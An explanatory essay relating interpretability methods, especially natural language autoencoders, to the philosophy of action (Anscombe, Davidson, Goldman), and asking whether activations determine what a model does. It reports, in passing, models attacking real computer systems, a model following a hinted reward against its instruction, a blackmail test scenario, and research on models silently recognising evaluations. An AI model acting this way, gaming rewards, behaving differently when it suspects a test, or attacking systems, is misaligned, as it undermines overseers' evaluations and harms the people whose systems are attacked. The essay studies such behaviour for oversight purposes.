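# Whether a model's internal activations determine what it does or only how it computes

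## What do interpretability methods read, and what is being asked of them?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, consists of billions of numerical settings learned from text rather than written by programmers. Reading these settings directly tells a person almost nothing about why the model gave one answer rather than another. Researchers therefore record the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each stage while processing a particular input. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers use these activations to try to work out the model's mechanism, meaning the internal parts and causal steps that turn its input into its output.

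For years the field mainly aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from that goal to problems that bear more directly on safety. The team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, has made a similar shift, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives some of the reasons. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning in a chain of thought, so people who read the chain of thought catch less. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

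Answering that requires more than a mechanism. The sentence "the model was hiding its tracks" describes an action and includes a claim about its purpose. A record of the model's behaviour, meaning its outputs described without reference to purpose, leaves out that claim. A record of its activations is a table of numbers, and researchers take several steps to get from those numbers to the sentence, adding assumptions along the way.

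### One step of a language-model agent

Suppose a user asks an agent, a language model that can operate software, to free up space on a full disk. The request reaches the model as text, along with the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands. The vectors then pass through the model's layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer takes in the vectors for the current token and the tokens before it, and adds its own result to a running total:

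h after layer l+1 = h after layer l + what layer l+1 computes

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most of the methods below read it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, sets how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, each with new activations at every layer.

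Some of those tokens may form a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its settings. Here, it might be a command to delete an old directory. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software, called the harness, picks out the request, runs the command and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then produces another request or a final answer. Together AI, which hosts models, adds in its documentation that the developer's code determines whether the requested command runs.

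Distinguishing output, action and effect helps here because ordinary speech conflates them. The output is the string of tokens that spells the delete command. The effect is what then happens on the disk. Nothing happens if the harness blocks the command, and only a copy disappears if the harness runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off practice environment. If the command runs on the real disk, the directory is gone, and perhaps the only backup of someone's work with it. The action is what the agent did, which people could describe as freeing up space, obeying the user or destroying the backup. Usage is not settled even within one company. Anthropic writes in its developer guide that the model can describe actions such as sending an email but that only a tool can perform them, while Lindsey writes of Claude itself engaging in cyber exploits.

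### Reading activations with probes and sparse features

The simplest reading tool is the probe. Researchers collect activations from texts they have already labelled, such as true and false statements, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) classes probes as correlational. A successful probe shows that the label can be recovered from the activation, but the model may not use that information. If the false statements in the training set were also longer, the probe may have learned to detect length rather than falsehood.

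Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. The sparse kind rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a very large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … , with nearly all the weights a equal to zero

Each direction d is a feature, and the method turns an activation into a short list of active features. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they share. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, training plays no part in the naming, because it rewards accurate rebuilding of the activation whether or not anyone can make sense of the directions. A label can predict quite well where a feature will be active even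 if it names only something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to.

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use it both for a direction inside the model and for what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In philosophers' terms, the direction is the vehicle and what it represents is the content. A report that "the deception feature was active" therefore combines a measurement of a vehicle with an interpretation of its content, and only the measurement comes directly from the activations.

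### Changing activations to test for causes

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the model's activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and copy an activation from the second run into the first. If the answer to "which city is it in?" changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activation had a causal influence on the answer. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the residual stream during a single run and see how the output changes. The vector is often the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts.

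Circuit tracing combines reading a model's features with intervening on them. Researchers first train a replacement model, built from readable features, to imitate the original's computations. They then draw a graph of which features contributed to which others on the way to the output. Šekrst and Geld take their benchmark from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a feature labelled "Texas" becoming active before the model produced "Austin". To test the hypothesis that the model had used this feature to reach its answer, the researchers suppressed it and put one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if the label had been wrong.

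This is about the best evidence the field has for a claim about an intermediate step, although the features belong to the replacement model and only the final effect is visible in the original. Each graph also takes a good deal of human work for a single prompt, which is part of why a method that produces explanations in plain English is appealing.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the coded middle of an autoencoder with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, inserted where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor receives only those snippets and produces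 a vector. Training pushes that vector, ĥ, towards the original activation h by reducing the average squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation. In the finished Claude versions, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among activations.

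That loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The researchers get readable text by first training the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising it when it drifts too far from that style. They asked Claude to focus the summaries on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where a text breaks off. So some of the mental vocabulary in NLA output may come from this first stage, before the reconstruction training.

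NLAs bring out information that is hard to get otherwise. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of the 32 phrasings, the model did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

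NLAs also confabulate, meaning they produce false details in fluent prose. Given the opening line of a couplet about a carrot, one NLA quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specifics, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that confabulation in other models grows under this kind of training, and proposes a different training signal to curb it. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by using a judge model near the end of training to reward true statements and penalise false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

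A judge of that sort can check claims about the input text by comparing them with the text, but it has nothing similar to compare with claims about what the model was doing with the text. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented description, which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right vector. If the second claim is replaced with a false purpose, the score falls only as far as the new wording moves the vector. Good reconstruction therefore shows that a description is sufficient to locate an activation, but not whether it correctly states the activation's role.

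Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial reply, because NLAs can also be used to intervene. In one test they told Claude Opus 4.6 to give an odd number, while a line in its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even one. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. Odd answers became more common. The researchers read this as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept the causal link but question the word "belief", since a stored copy of the instructions, or a bare tendency towards one kind of output, would respond to the steering in the same way, so steering alone can't show which kind of state it is.

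### From an activation to "the model knew it was being tested"

One result from the same work shows how researchers get from activations to a claim about a model. Developers test models in staged scenarios, but these tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises the staging. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised this without writing it down.

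The researchers took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. From each transcript they picked 50 tokens of the model's response at random and generated an NLA description for each. A separate grading model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 examples. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if the grading model found awareness in at least one of its 50 descriptions.

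On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware. In 7 of those 10, no transcript mentioned a test. For comparison, the researchers checked 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 2 counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

That comparison matters a lot because the one-in-50 rule magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly marked one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware by accident (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The rule can also miss awareness. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell in the relevant passage of a long response.

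The researchers then steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the NLA measure moved in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. They conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of being tested, but add that the percentages are not calibrated, so a figure of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

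Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, states that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and that Claude "suspects it's being tested more often than it lets on". The second claim depends on several steps: a vector is turned into a description, the description is graded, the grades are summarised as a percentage, and the percentage is interpreted as a suspicion that Claude keeps to itself. The experiments support the early steps fairly well, and some internal state does differ between tests and ordinary use. But the phrases counted as awareness included "Consistent with swebench task format", which names the style of a well-known programming benchmark. A model could recognise that style without believing it is being tested, and Šekrst and Geld argue that a state tracking artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have passed every check.

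### Three meanings of "determine"

Someone who asks whether activations determine what a model does may be asking about fixing, identifying or predicting.

Whether activations fix what a model does is independent of what any observer knows. The question is whether a model could be doing different things in two runs with identical activations at every layer and every token. Better tools would not help answer it, since the example already assumes complete knowledge of the activations. The answer depends on what makes a description of an action correct.

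Identifying something concerns what an observer can learn. The bits of an encrypted file determine its contents, but a reader without the key cannot tell what those contents are. Conversely, a doctor can recognise measles by the rash, although a virus, not the rash, makes the illness measles. Similarly, a probe or an NLA might be a useful sign of what a model is doing even if the activation it reads is not what makes the description true.

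Prediction means working out what the model will output. For the next token this is close to arithmetic, because the final activation gives the scores and only the random draw remains. Over a longer stretch, results from tools enter the text and alter everything after them. Researchers often also want to predict what the model would have produced from a different input, which is harder. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

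The researchers gave a second model the original transcripts and asked it which edits of this sort would change the behaviour. Access to NLAs, sparse features or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) gave it no advantage over reading the transcript alone. The tool outputs usually covered both the edited detail and the behaviour, but the NLA descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had excluded steering and patching, which could have come close to running the experiment itself, so the result applies only to reading activations and not to intervening on them.

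Each of these meanings can apply to the output, the action or the effect, and success with one of the three does not guarantee success with the others. A researcher might predict the delete command exactly and still be unable to say whether the agent was tidying the disk or destroying evidence. The effect, losing the backup, depends on the harness and on what the directory held, which the model may never have received as text. It is also not yet clear whether tidying and destroying would be two different actions or one action under two descriptions, which is a question for theories of action.

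## What makes something one action rather than another?

Action individuation is the problem of deciding whether two descriptions pick out one action or two. The best-known example comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills the tank that supplies a house with drinking water. He knows that someone has poisoned the water, and he wants the political leaders in the house dead. An observer could truthfully say that he is moving his arm, pumping, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the household.

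### Intentional under a description

The man pumping may also be frightening a squirrel that he hasn't noticed. Both descriptions are true of him, but he frightens the squirrel unintentionally. Anscombe says that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) illustrates this with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally, although he struck only one blow. It would therefore be a mistake to sort actions into intentional and unintentional ones, because the same blow would belong in both groups.

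To find the descriptions under which someone acts intentionally, Anscombe uses the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a person's reason. The question has no application if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of a muscle as one falls asleep. "For no particular reason" is a perfectly good answer, and leaves the action intentional. Asked repeatedly of the man at the pump, the question brings out a series:

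- A: he is moving his arm up and down
- B: he is operating the pump
- C: he is replenishing the water supply
- D: he is poisoning the household

Each line gives his reason for doing what the line above describes. He moves his arm to operate the pump, operates it to replenish the supply, and replenishes the supply to poison the household. Anscombe calls this order of means and ends the A–D order. The man need not have recited it to himself, and his planning would have gone in reverse, from the poisoning he wanted to the arm movement he could make there and then.

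The series has a limit. Suppose the man hopes that a much better government will take over once these leaders are gone. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads Anscombe as saying that the action stops before this point, because the man has no working idea of how poisoning the household would lead to good government. He only hopes for that result while he poisons the household. Anscombe also holds that a person can't intend to do one thing in order to achieve another while accepting that the first will not lead to the second. If the man accepted that the poison had lost its strength, he could no longer be pumping in order to poison anyone.

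Anscombe then changes the story so that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If that is true, "to poison them" is not his answer to "Why?", and he does not poison them intentionally in her sense, though he may still be much to blame. His word counts for a lot, but the surrounding facts can show it to be false. She would want to know whether pumping was his usual job, and whether he did anything outside it that helped the poisoning along.

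### One action or several?

Anscombe thinks the man performs one action, which has these four descriptions and many others. Treating the descriptions as four actions would be like counting Dickens as two men because he wrote both *David Copperfield* and *Bleak House*.

Donald Davidson, the philosopher whose work most shaped the later debate, agreed with her and supplied an argument. In "Agency" (1971), collected in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a queen kills a king by moving her hand so that poison pours into his ear. If the killing were a second action, caused by the hand movement, the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, and she would still have something to do after moving her hand. But she has nothing left to do, because the poison acts without her further help. Moving her hand in that way was doing something that caused his death, and doing something that causes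 a death is killing. Davidson concludes that the movement and the killing are one event. Calling that event a killing mentions one of its consequences but does not make the consequence part of the event.

Alvin Goldman argued in a 1970 book that when someone does one thing by doing another, the two are separate actions. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a University of Notre Dame seminar handout, sets out his argument, which relies on the logical rule that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Suppose John shoots Smith dead. John's pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off, but it sounds wrong to say that his killing Smith caused the gun to go off. Or suppose John's piano playing wakes one neighbour and sends another to sleep. His playing woke the first neighbour, but his putting the second to sleep surely did not.

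Goldman also argues from the word "by." John killed Smith by pulling the trigger. If the killing and the pulling were the same action, it would also be true that he pulled the trigger by killing Smith and that he killed Smith by killing Smith, but neither is true. Goldman proposes that an action is a person's having a certain property at a certain time, such as the property of turning on a light. People can flip a switch without turning on a light, so flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties and therefore different actions.

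Goldman's view produces a great many actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling would be doing three pumpings: a pumping, a pumping at noon and a pumping with a smile. Goldman would also have to reject the apparently harmless step from "the man's pumping occurred at noon" to "the man's pumping was his pumping at noon".

Those who count the killing and the trigger-pulling as one action can reply to the arguments about causes in two ways. The first is to accept the odd sentences as true. If John's killing Smith consisted in his pulling the trigger, then the killing did make the gun go off. The second is to say that in some sentences, replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. For example, someone can believe that Cicero was a Roman and that Tully was a Greek, although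 Cicero and Tully were the same man. The Notre Dame handout expresses doubt that sentences about causes are usually of this kind, so the first reply is safer.

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a harder problem in a 1971 paper, "The Time of a Killing". Suppose A shoots B at dawn, and B dies at dusk. When did A kill B? If the killing is the shooting, A had already killed B while B was still alive. If the killing lasted until dusk, A could have been asleep for most of it, or died before it ended. Thomson preferred to treat such actions as sequences that include some of their effects. In *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, Bennett agrees with her that no short answer is satisfactory, because "at dawn" suggests that B died at dawn and "at dusk" suggests that A did something at dusk. But Bennett denies that this makes the notion of the time of a killing hazy.

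Davidson's defenders can compare the killing to a man's marriage to "his widow". The description is true of the woman he married, because she later became his widow, but nobody could have described her that way at the wedding. Similarly, the shooting at dawn was a killing, but nobody could call it one until the victim died at dusk. Davidson gave up his first solution to the puzzle and later proposed a different one. *When Did the Killing Occur?* defends a compromise in which killings have a time and place, but less precise ones than shootings do. *Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* (2020) attributes the puzzle to the assumption that there must be an event to locate, and treats the killing as a process instead. A process can have early and late stages without there being two things, just as an oak was once an acorn.

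Much of this disagreement is about how to count actions. As the Notre Dame handout notes, Goldman recognises no action that Anscombe and Davidson deny. All three accept that John pulled a trigger and that he killed Smith. Someone who wants to know what a person did usually cares more about which descriptions are true, and under which of them the person acted intentionally. A further description, such as that John killed Smith, is often true because of something that happens after the person has stopped moving.

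### Basic actions and their effects

The man poisons the household by replenishing the supply, and replenishes the supply by operating the pump. This chain must end somewhere, or he would have to do infinitely many things before he could do anything. Many philosophers conclude that some actions are basic, meaning that the agent does not do them by doing something else. Moving one's arm is the usual example. Roughly, Goldman counts a kind of act as basic if a person can do it at will without knowing what causes it. Most people can raise an arm without knowing which muscles are involved, but turning on a light takes some knowledge of switches.

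Davidson holds that our basic actions, which he calls primitive, are movements of the body, in a broad sense that includes standing still and mental acts such as deciding. He also thinks that descriptions such as "killing the king" refer to those same events, so he concludes, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He later added that this sentence is misleading out of context. Someone who moves the earth does, in one sense, do more than move their body, because the movement has an enormous effect.

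Effects can extend what someone has done almost without limit. In one of Davidson's examples, a man moves his finger, which flips a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a prowler. So the man flipped the switch, turned on the light and alerted the prowler, even if he didn't know the prowler was there. Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, because a description of an action can be stretched to include more and more of its results. Goldman explains the same facts by saying that one act generates others, and he thinks this can also happen in ways that don't depend on results. Someone who moves a chess piece can checkmate an opponent because of the rules of chess, and someone who jumps 18 feet outjumps Jim if Jim jumped only 15.

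The accordion effect applies only when the person did something intentionally. Suppose that a naval officer presses a button to call for tea, and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. He sank the ship unintentionally, but it is still something he did, because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but nobody would say that he sank it. In Davidson's view, a person is the agent of an event if there is at least one description under which he did it intentionally.

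Some of Anscombe's followers think that Davidson draws the boundary of an action in the wrong place. A passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) contrasts their view with his. In their view, walking is a way of moving that needs a surface to walk on, rather than leg movements plus some events that the legs cause, and hammering is a movement that includes the hammer. Michael Thompson, a philosopher in Anscombe's tradition, questions whether there are any basic actions. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone across a yard also intentionally pushes it halfway, a quarter of the way, and so on, so every action has smaller actions inside it.

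### What does intention add?

If the officer's fall and his press of the button could look the same from outside, what is the difference between them? Ludwig Wittgenstein, who taught Anscombe, asked a more general version of this question. An arm goes up whenever someone raises it, but it can also go up without anyone raising it, so what does raising an arm involve besides the arm going up?

Davidson's answer, in a 1963 essay, was that an agent acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together both make sense of the action and cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Larry also likes cream soda and knows that Gus sells it, so either pair of attitudes would make sense of his trip. Davidson argues that if Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda, the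 difference must be that the first pair caused him to go and the second did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes needs another explanation of that difference. Some philosophers appeal to purposes and to what Larry would have done in other circumstances. He would still have gone if Gus had run out of soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair.

Davidson later thought that beliefs and desires were not enough, and that intending was a separate state of mind. Michael Bratman took this further by treating intention as a commitment to a plan. The causal view remained, in outline, that a movement is an intentional action because certain states of mind cause it.

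Davidson also saw the main difficulty. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they caused his hands to open, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another of Davidson's cases, the deviation comes later. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The shot was intentional and caused the death the gunman wanted, but he hardly killed his victim intentionally in that way.

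Causal theorists have tried to say what the right kind of chain is. Some require that the intention be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require that the movement be sensitive to information. The climber's movement fails this test, because his hands would have opened in the same way even if he had noticed that a safety latch held the rope. Harry Frankfurt argued that the theory should account for what guides a movement while it is happening, not only what set it off. The obvious remedy for the pigs example is to require that events follow the agent's plan. These proposals deal with many of the examples, but no version has won general agreement, and Davidson himself doubted that anyone could spell out the right kind of chain in full.

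Anscombe argues that calling an action intentional does not attribute to it some further feature that was present at the time, so it is a mistake to look for one. Millgram reconstructs her reasoning with a cook who is chopping vegetables for a salad, unaware that there is soap on the board. He means to make a salad, but not to put soap in it. If his intention were a separate item added to the chopping, it would have to single out "making a salad" from all the descriptions of what he was doing. But nothing in the chopping would limit which description that was, and the same movements could equally become commuting to work or enlisting in the army.

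Millgram does not find this argument convincing as it stands, and he has a point. A defender of inner intentions can say that an intention is a state that directs what the body does, and so is more than a label added afterwards. A state that directed someone's chopping in the normal way could hardly be an intention to enlist. Anscombe's argument is therefore good against treating an intention as something like a sentence that passes through the mind, but weaker against treating it as a state that philosophers identify by its role in controlling movement.

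Anscombe's discussion of the man at the pump is aimed at the first target. He might say to himself, as he pumps, "I am only earning my wages." Anscombe argues that an interior act like this could not settle what he is doing. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead, 2009) describes her positive view, which is that intentions exist in the actions they shape and that it makes no sense to ask what they are apart from those actions. On this view, the A–D order is the structure of the pumping itself.

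### Knowing what one is doing

On Anscombe's account, the agent's own understanding of that structure unifies it. A person writing on a board can say what she is writing without looking, while anyone else in the room would have to look. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge and says that people have it "without observation". She means to exclude inner observation too, and early in the book she dismisses introspection as a way of explaining intention.

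She explains the difference with two lists. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he puts in his basket. At the end the lists may be identical. But if the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective has made a mistake in the list and should correct it, whereas if the shopper's list does not match, the shopper has made a mistake in what he did and should change what is in the basket. Practical knowledge resembles the shopper's list because it sets the standard for the action. The action of the man at the pump counts as an intentional poisoning partly because he understands what he is doing as poisoning the household.

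Newstead argues that a teacher who has planned what to put on the board knows what she is going to write before she begins. Many philosophers have suspected that she knows what she is doing from feeling her hand move, but Newstead replies that this feedback takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain. People also know what they are doing under broad descriptions, such as "raising my arm", without knowing which muscles they are using. If the chalk breaks and no words appear, Newstead says, the teacher did not know that she would write them, but she was not mistaken about what she was setting out to write.

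Davidson's famous counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He has no confidence that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, sets out a reply by Michael Thompson and Will Small. An ordinary copier can check the stack and write again on any sheets that came out blank, so he knows that he is making ten copies even if his first attempt reaches only six. A copier who gets only one attempt does not know this, but Thompson and Small think his success would be too lucky to count as intentional, like winning a lottery. Kirley finds the comparison unfair because the one-shot copier, unlike a lottery winner, would have shown an ability that he could use again. A dancer with stage fright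 may be astonished to land a difficult step but still land it intentionally.

*Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter, 2022) uses the example of the baseball player Albert Pujols. In 2003 his batting average was .359, meaning that he got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official attempts, when the major-league average was .263. His hits came from superb control of the bat, and it would be strange to deny that he got them intentionally. But he failed nearly two times in three, so he could not usually have known as he swung that he was getting a hit, because knowledge requires that one could not easily have been wrong. The same problem arises outside sport. When a cook who often spills egg down the side of the bowl cracks one cleanly, the cook still does so on purpose.

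Carlotta Pavese replies that the batter knows something weaker, namely that swinging in this way is likely enough to produce a hit. Shepherd and Carter answer with a pessimistic basketball player who makes half of her shots but believes that she will make only a quarter. Her belief is false, so it isn't knowledge, yet she scores intentionally when she scores. John Schwenkler concedes that there are exceptions, but holds that knowing what one is doing is the normal case and that exceptions need a special explanation. This view is harder to maintain if the exceptions include much of sport and some of cooking.

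The strict claim, that people know everything they are doing intentionally, therefore looks false. Davidson accepted a weaker claim, that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description, and these cases don't refute it. Pujols knows that he is swinging the bat, and the copier knows that he is writing. Shepherd and Carter leave open whether the weaker claim is true. Anscombe's followers also have to explain how an agent's knowledge must be connected to what happens for his success not to be an accident. Carter and Shepherd note in another paper that this is close to the problem that deviant chains raise for Davidson.

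### What could an examination of inner states find?

Davidson's view offers more hope of learning what a person is doing by examining their inner states, because if reasons are causes, an investigator can look for them there. But finding a suitable desire and belief would not be enough, because Larry has two suitable pairs and acts on only one. The investigator would have to find out which pair moved him and, given the climber case, how it did so. Davidson also denied that any strict laws connect events described psychologically with events described physically. He thought that people attribute beliefs and intentions partly by fitting someone's movements and thoughts into a rational pattern. So even with a complete physical record of Larry's brain, the investigator would have no rule for working out his reasons from it.

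Anscombe would expect much less from the same examination. An investigator who found the words "only earning my wages" running through the man's head would not yet know what he was doing at the pump. The investigator would need to know what his job was, what else he had done to help the poisoning, and what he would say if asked why he was pumping. Inner states might still be good evidence about some of this, particularly if they showed what he would do on learning that the water was clean. But they would be evidence about an order that includes the pump and the house, not about an intention that existed apart from that order.

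Both would agree that the man's inner states cannot make it true that he is poisoning anyone, because if the water is clean, he is only trying to. Goldman would add that an examination might reveal the basic act but miss other acts it generates, since those can depend on how a light is wired or on the rules of chess. Thomson would say that an investigator who examined her gunman at dawn saw only the beginning of a killing that ended at dusk. Davidson would say that the investigator saw the whole killing, though nobody could yet have known that it was one.

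## Can the same activations belong to different actions?

A single pair of runs with the same activations but different actions would refute the strong claim that activations determine what a model does. Philosophers have tested similar claims about people since the 1970s by imagining exact duplicates in different surroundings. With language models, the duplicates are real, because anyone with a model's weights (its learned numerical settings) can run the same model repeatedly.

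### The random draw

Suppose that the agent clearing a full disk reaches a point where only two tokens are in play. "Delete" has a score of 2, and "ask", which would begin a question to the user, has a score of 1. With two candidates, the usual formula depends only on the gap between the scores and on the temperature T:

probability of "delete" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 1) / T))

The probabilities are 0.73 for "delete" and 0.27 for "ask" at temperature 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.5. The activations are the same at both settings because the software applies the temperature after the last layer. At a given temperature, the activations determine the probabilities, and a random draw selects the token. In 100 runs at temperature 1, the agent would delete in about 73 and ask in about 27, and nobody could tell from the activations before the draw which runs would delete.

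At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token. It then picks "Delete" every time, and the activations do determine the next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time. If the top two scores are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is higher. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B received one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. Its output in a batch of eight identical prompts first differed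 from its output for the prompt alone at token 58, while the outputs in the other three batches matched. These cases don't contradict the strong claim, because rounding changes the activations themselves.

The random draw is also a weaker counterexample than it looks. The activations before a draw don't determine its result, but the model takes the drawn token as input on the next step, so runs that draw "delete" and runs that draw "ask" have different activations from then on. If two whole runs have the same activations at every layer and token, they therefore have the same tokens, except perhaps the last one, which the model may never take as input.

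Some would also count the random draw as part of the agent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply questions about representation mainly to the language model, and questions about dispositions to act mainly to the chatbot that developers build by sampling from it. On that division, the random number generator is part of what acts, although it has no activations.

### One tool call, two deeds

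A better counterexample keeps every token the same. An agent working for a shop makes a tool call to email a customer that she will get a refund. In one run, the harness passes the call to a live mail server. In the other, a developer has connected the harness to a mock, a test stand-in that sends nothing but returns exactly the text the real server would. Suppose the random draws are also the same. In both runs, the agent receives "Message sent" and reports to the shop that it has told the customer. Every activation matches, but the customer gets an email only in the live run.

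"It emailed Novak" is therefore true of one run and false of the other, so the activations don't determine whether that description is true. If they did, it would be true of both runs or of neither. The difference also matters in practice, because Claude models attacked real systems in 2026 during what were meant to be tests.

The same is true of human actions. Steward (2001), in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*, remarks that most descriptions of actions apply only in a certain context. For example, moving a finger can't be alerting a prowler unless there is a prowler to alert. On Davidson's way of counting, each mail run contains one action of the same basic kind, making the tool call, and in the live run that action is also sending an email.

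A defender of the strong claim might count the harness as part of the agent, so that the two agents differ inside, but this doesn't help the claim about activations, since a harness has none. The developer could also leave the harness alone and replace the mail company's server with the mock. Philosophy of mind does have a precedent for drawing the boundary this widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes Otto, a man with early Alzheimer's disease who keeps the address of a museum in his notebook. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the entry is one of his beliefs. Boundaries are still harder to draw in software because, as Cappelen and Dever (2021) point out in *Making AI Intelligible*, programs split into smaller programs and merge into larger ones much more easily than people do.

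In the mail example, different things happen outside the model. But descriptions of actions that depend on rules or authority can differ even when all the immediate effects match. Suppose agents at two firms use the same command to open a payroll folder, read the same figures and write the same summary. The first has permission, but the second has in effect trespassed, because a manager withdrew its permission an hour earlier and nobody has updated its instructions or locked the folder. Promising works similarly. If a shop has authorised its chatbot to make offers, the message "We will match that price" may commit the shop. The same words may commit nobody if the chatbot lacks that authority or the "customer" is a member of staff on a training exercise.

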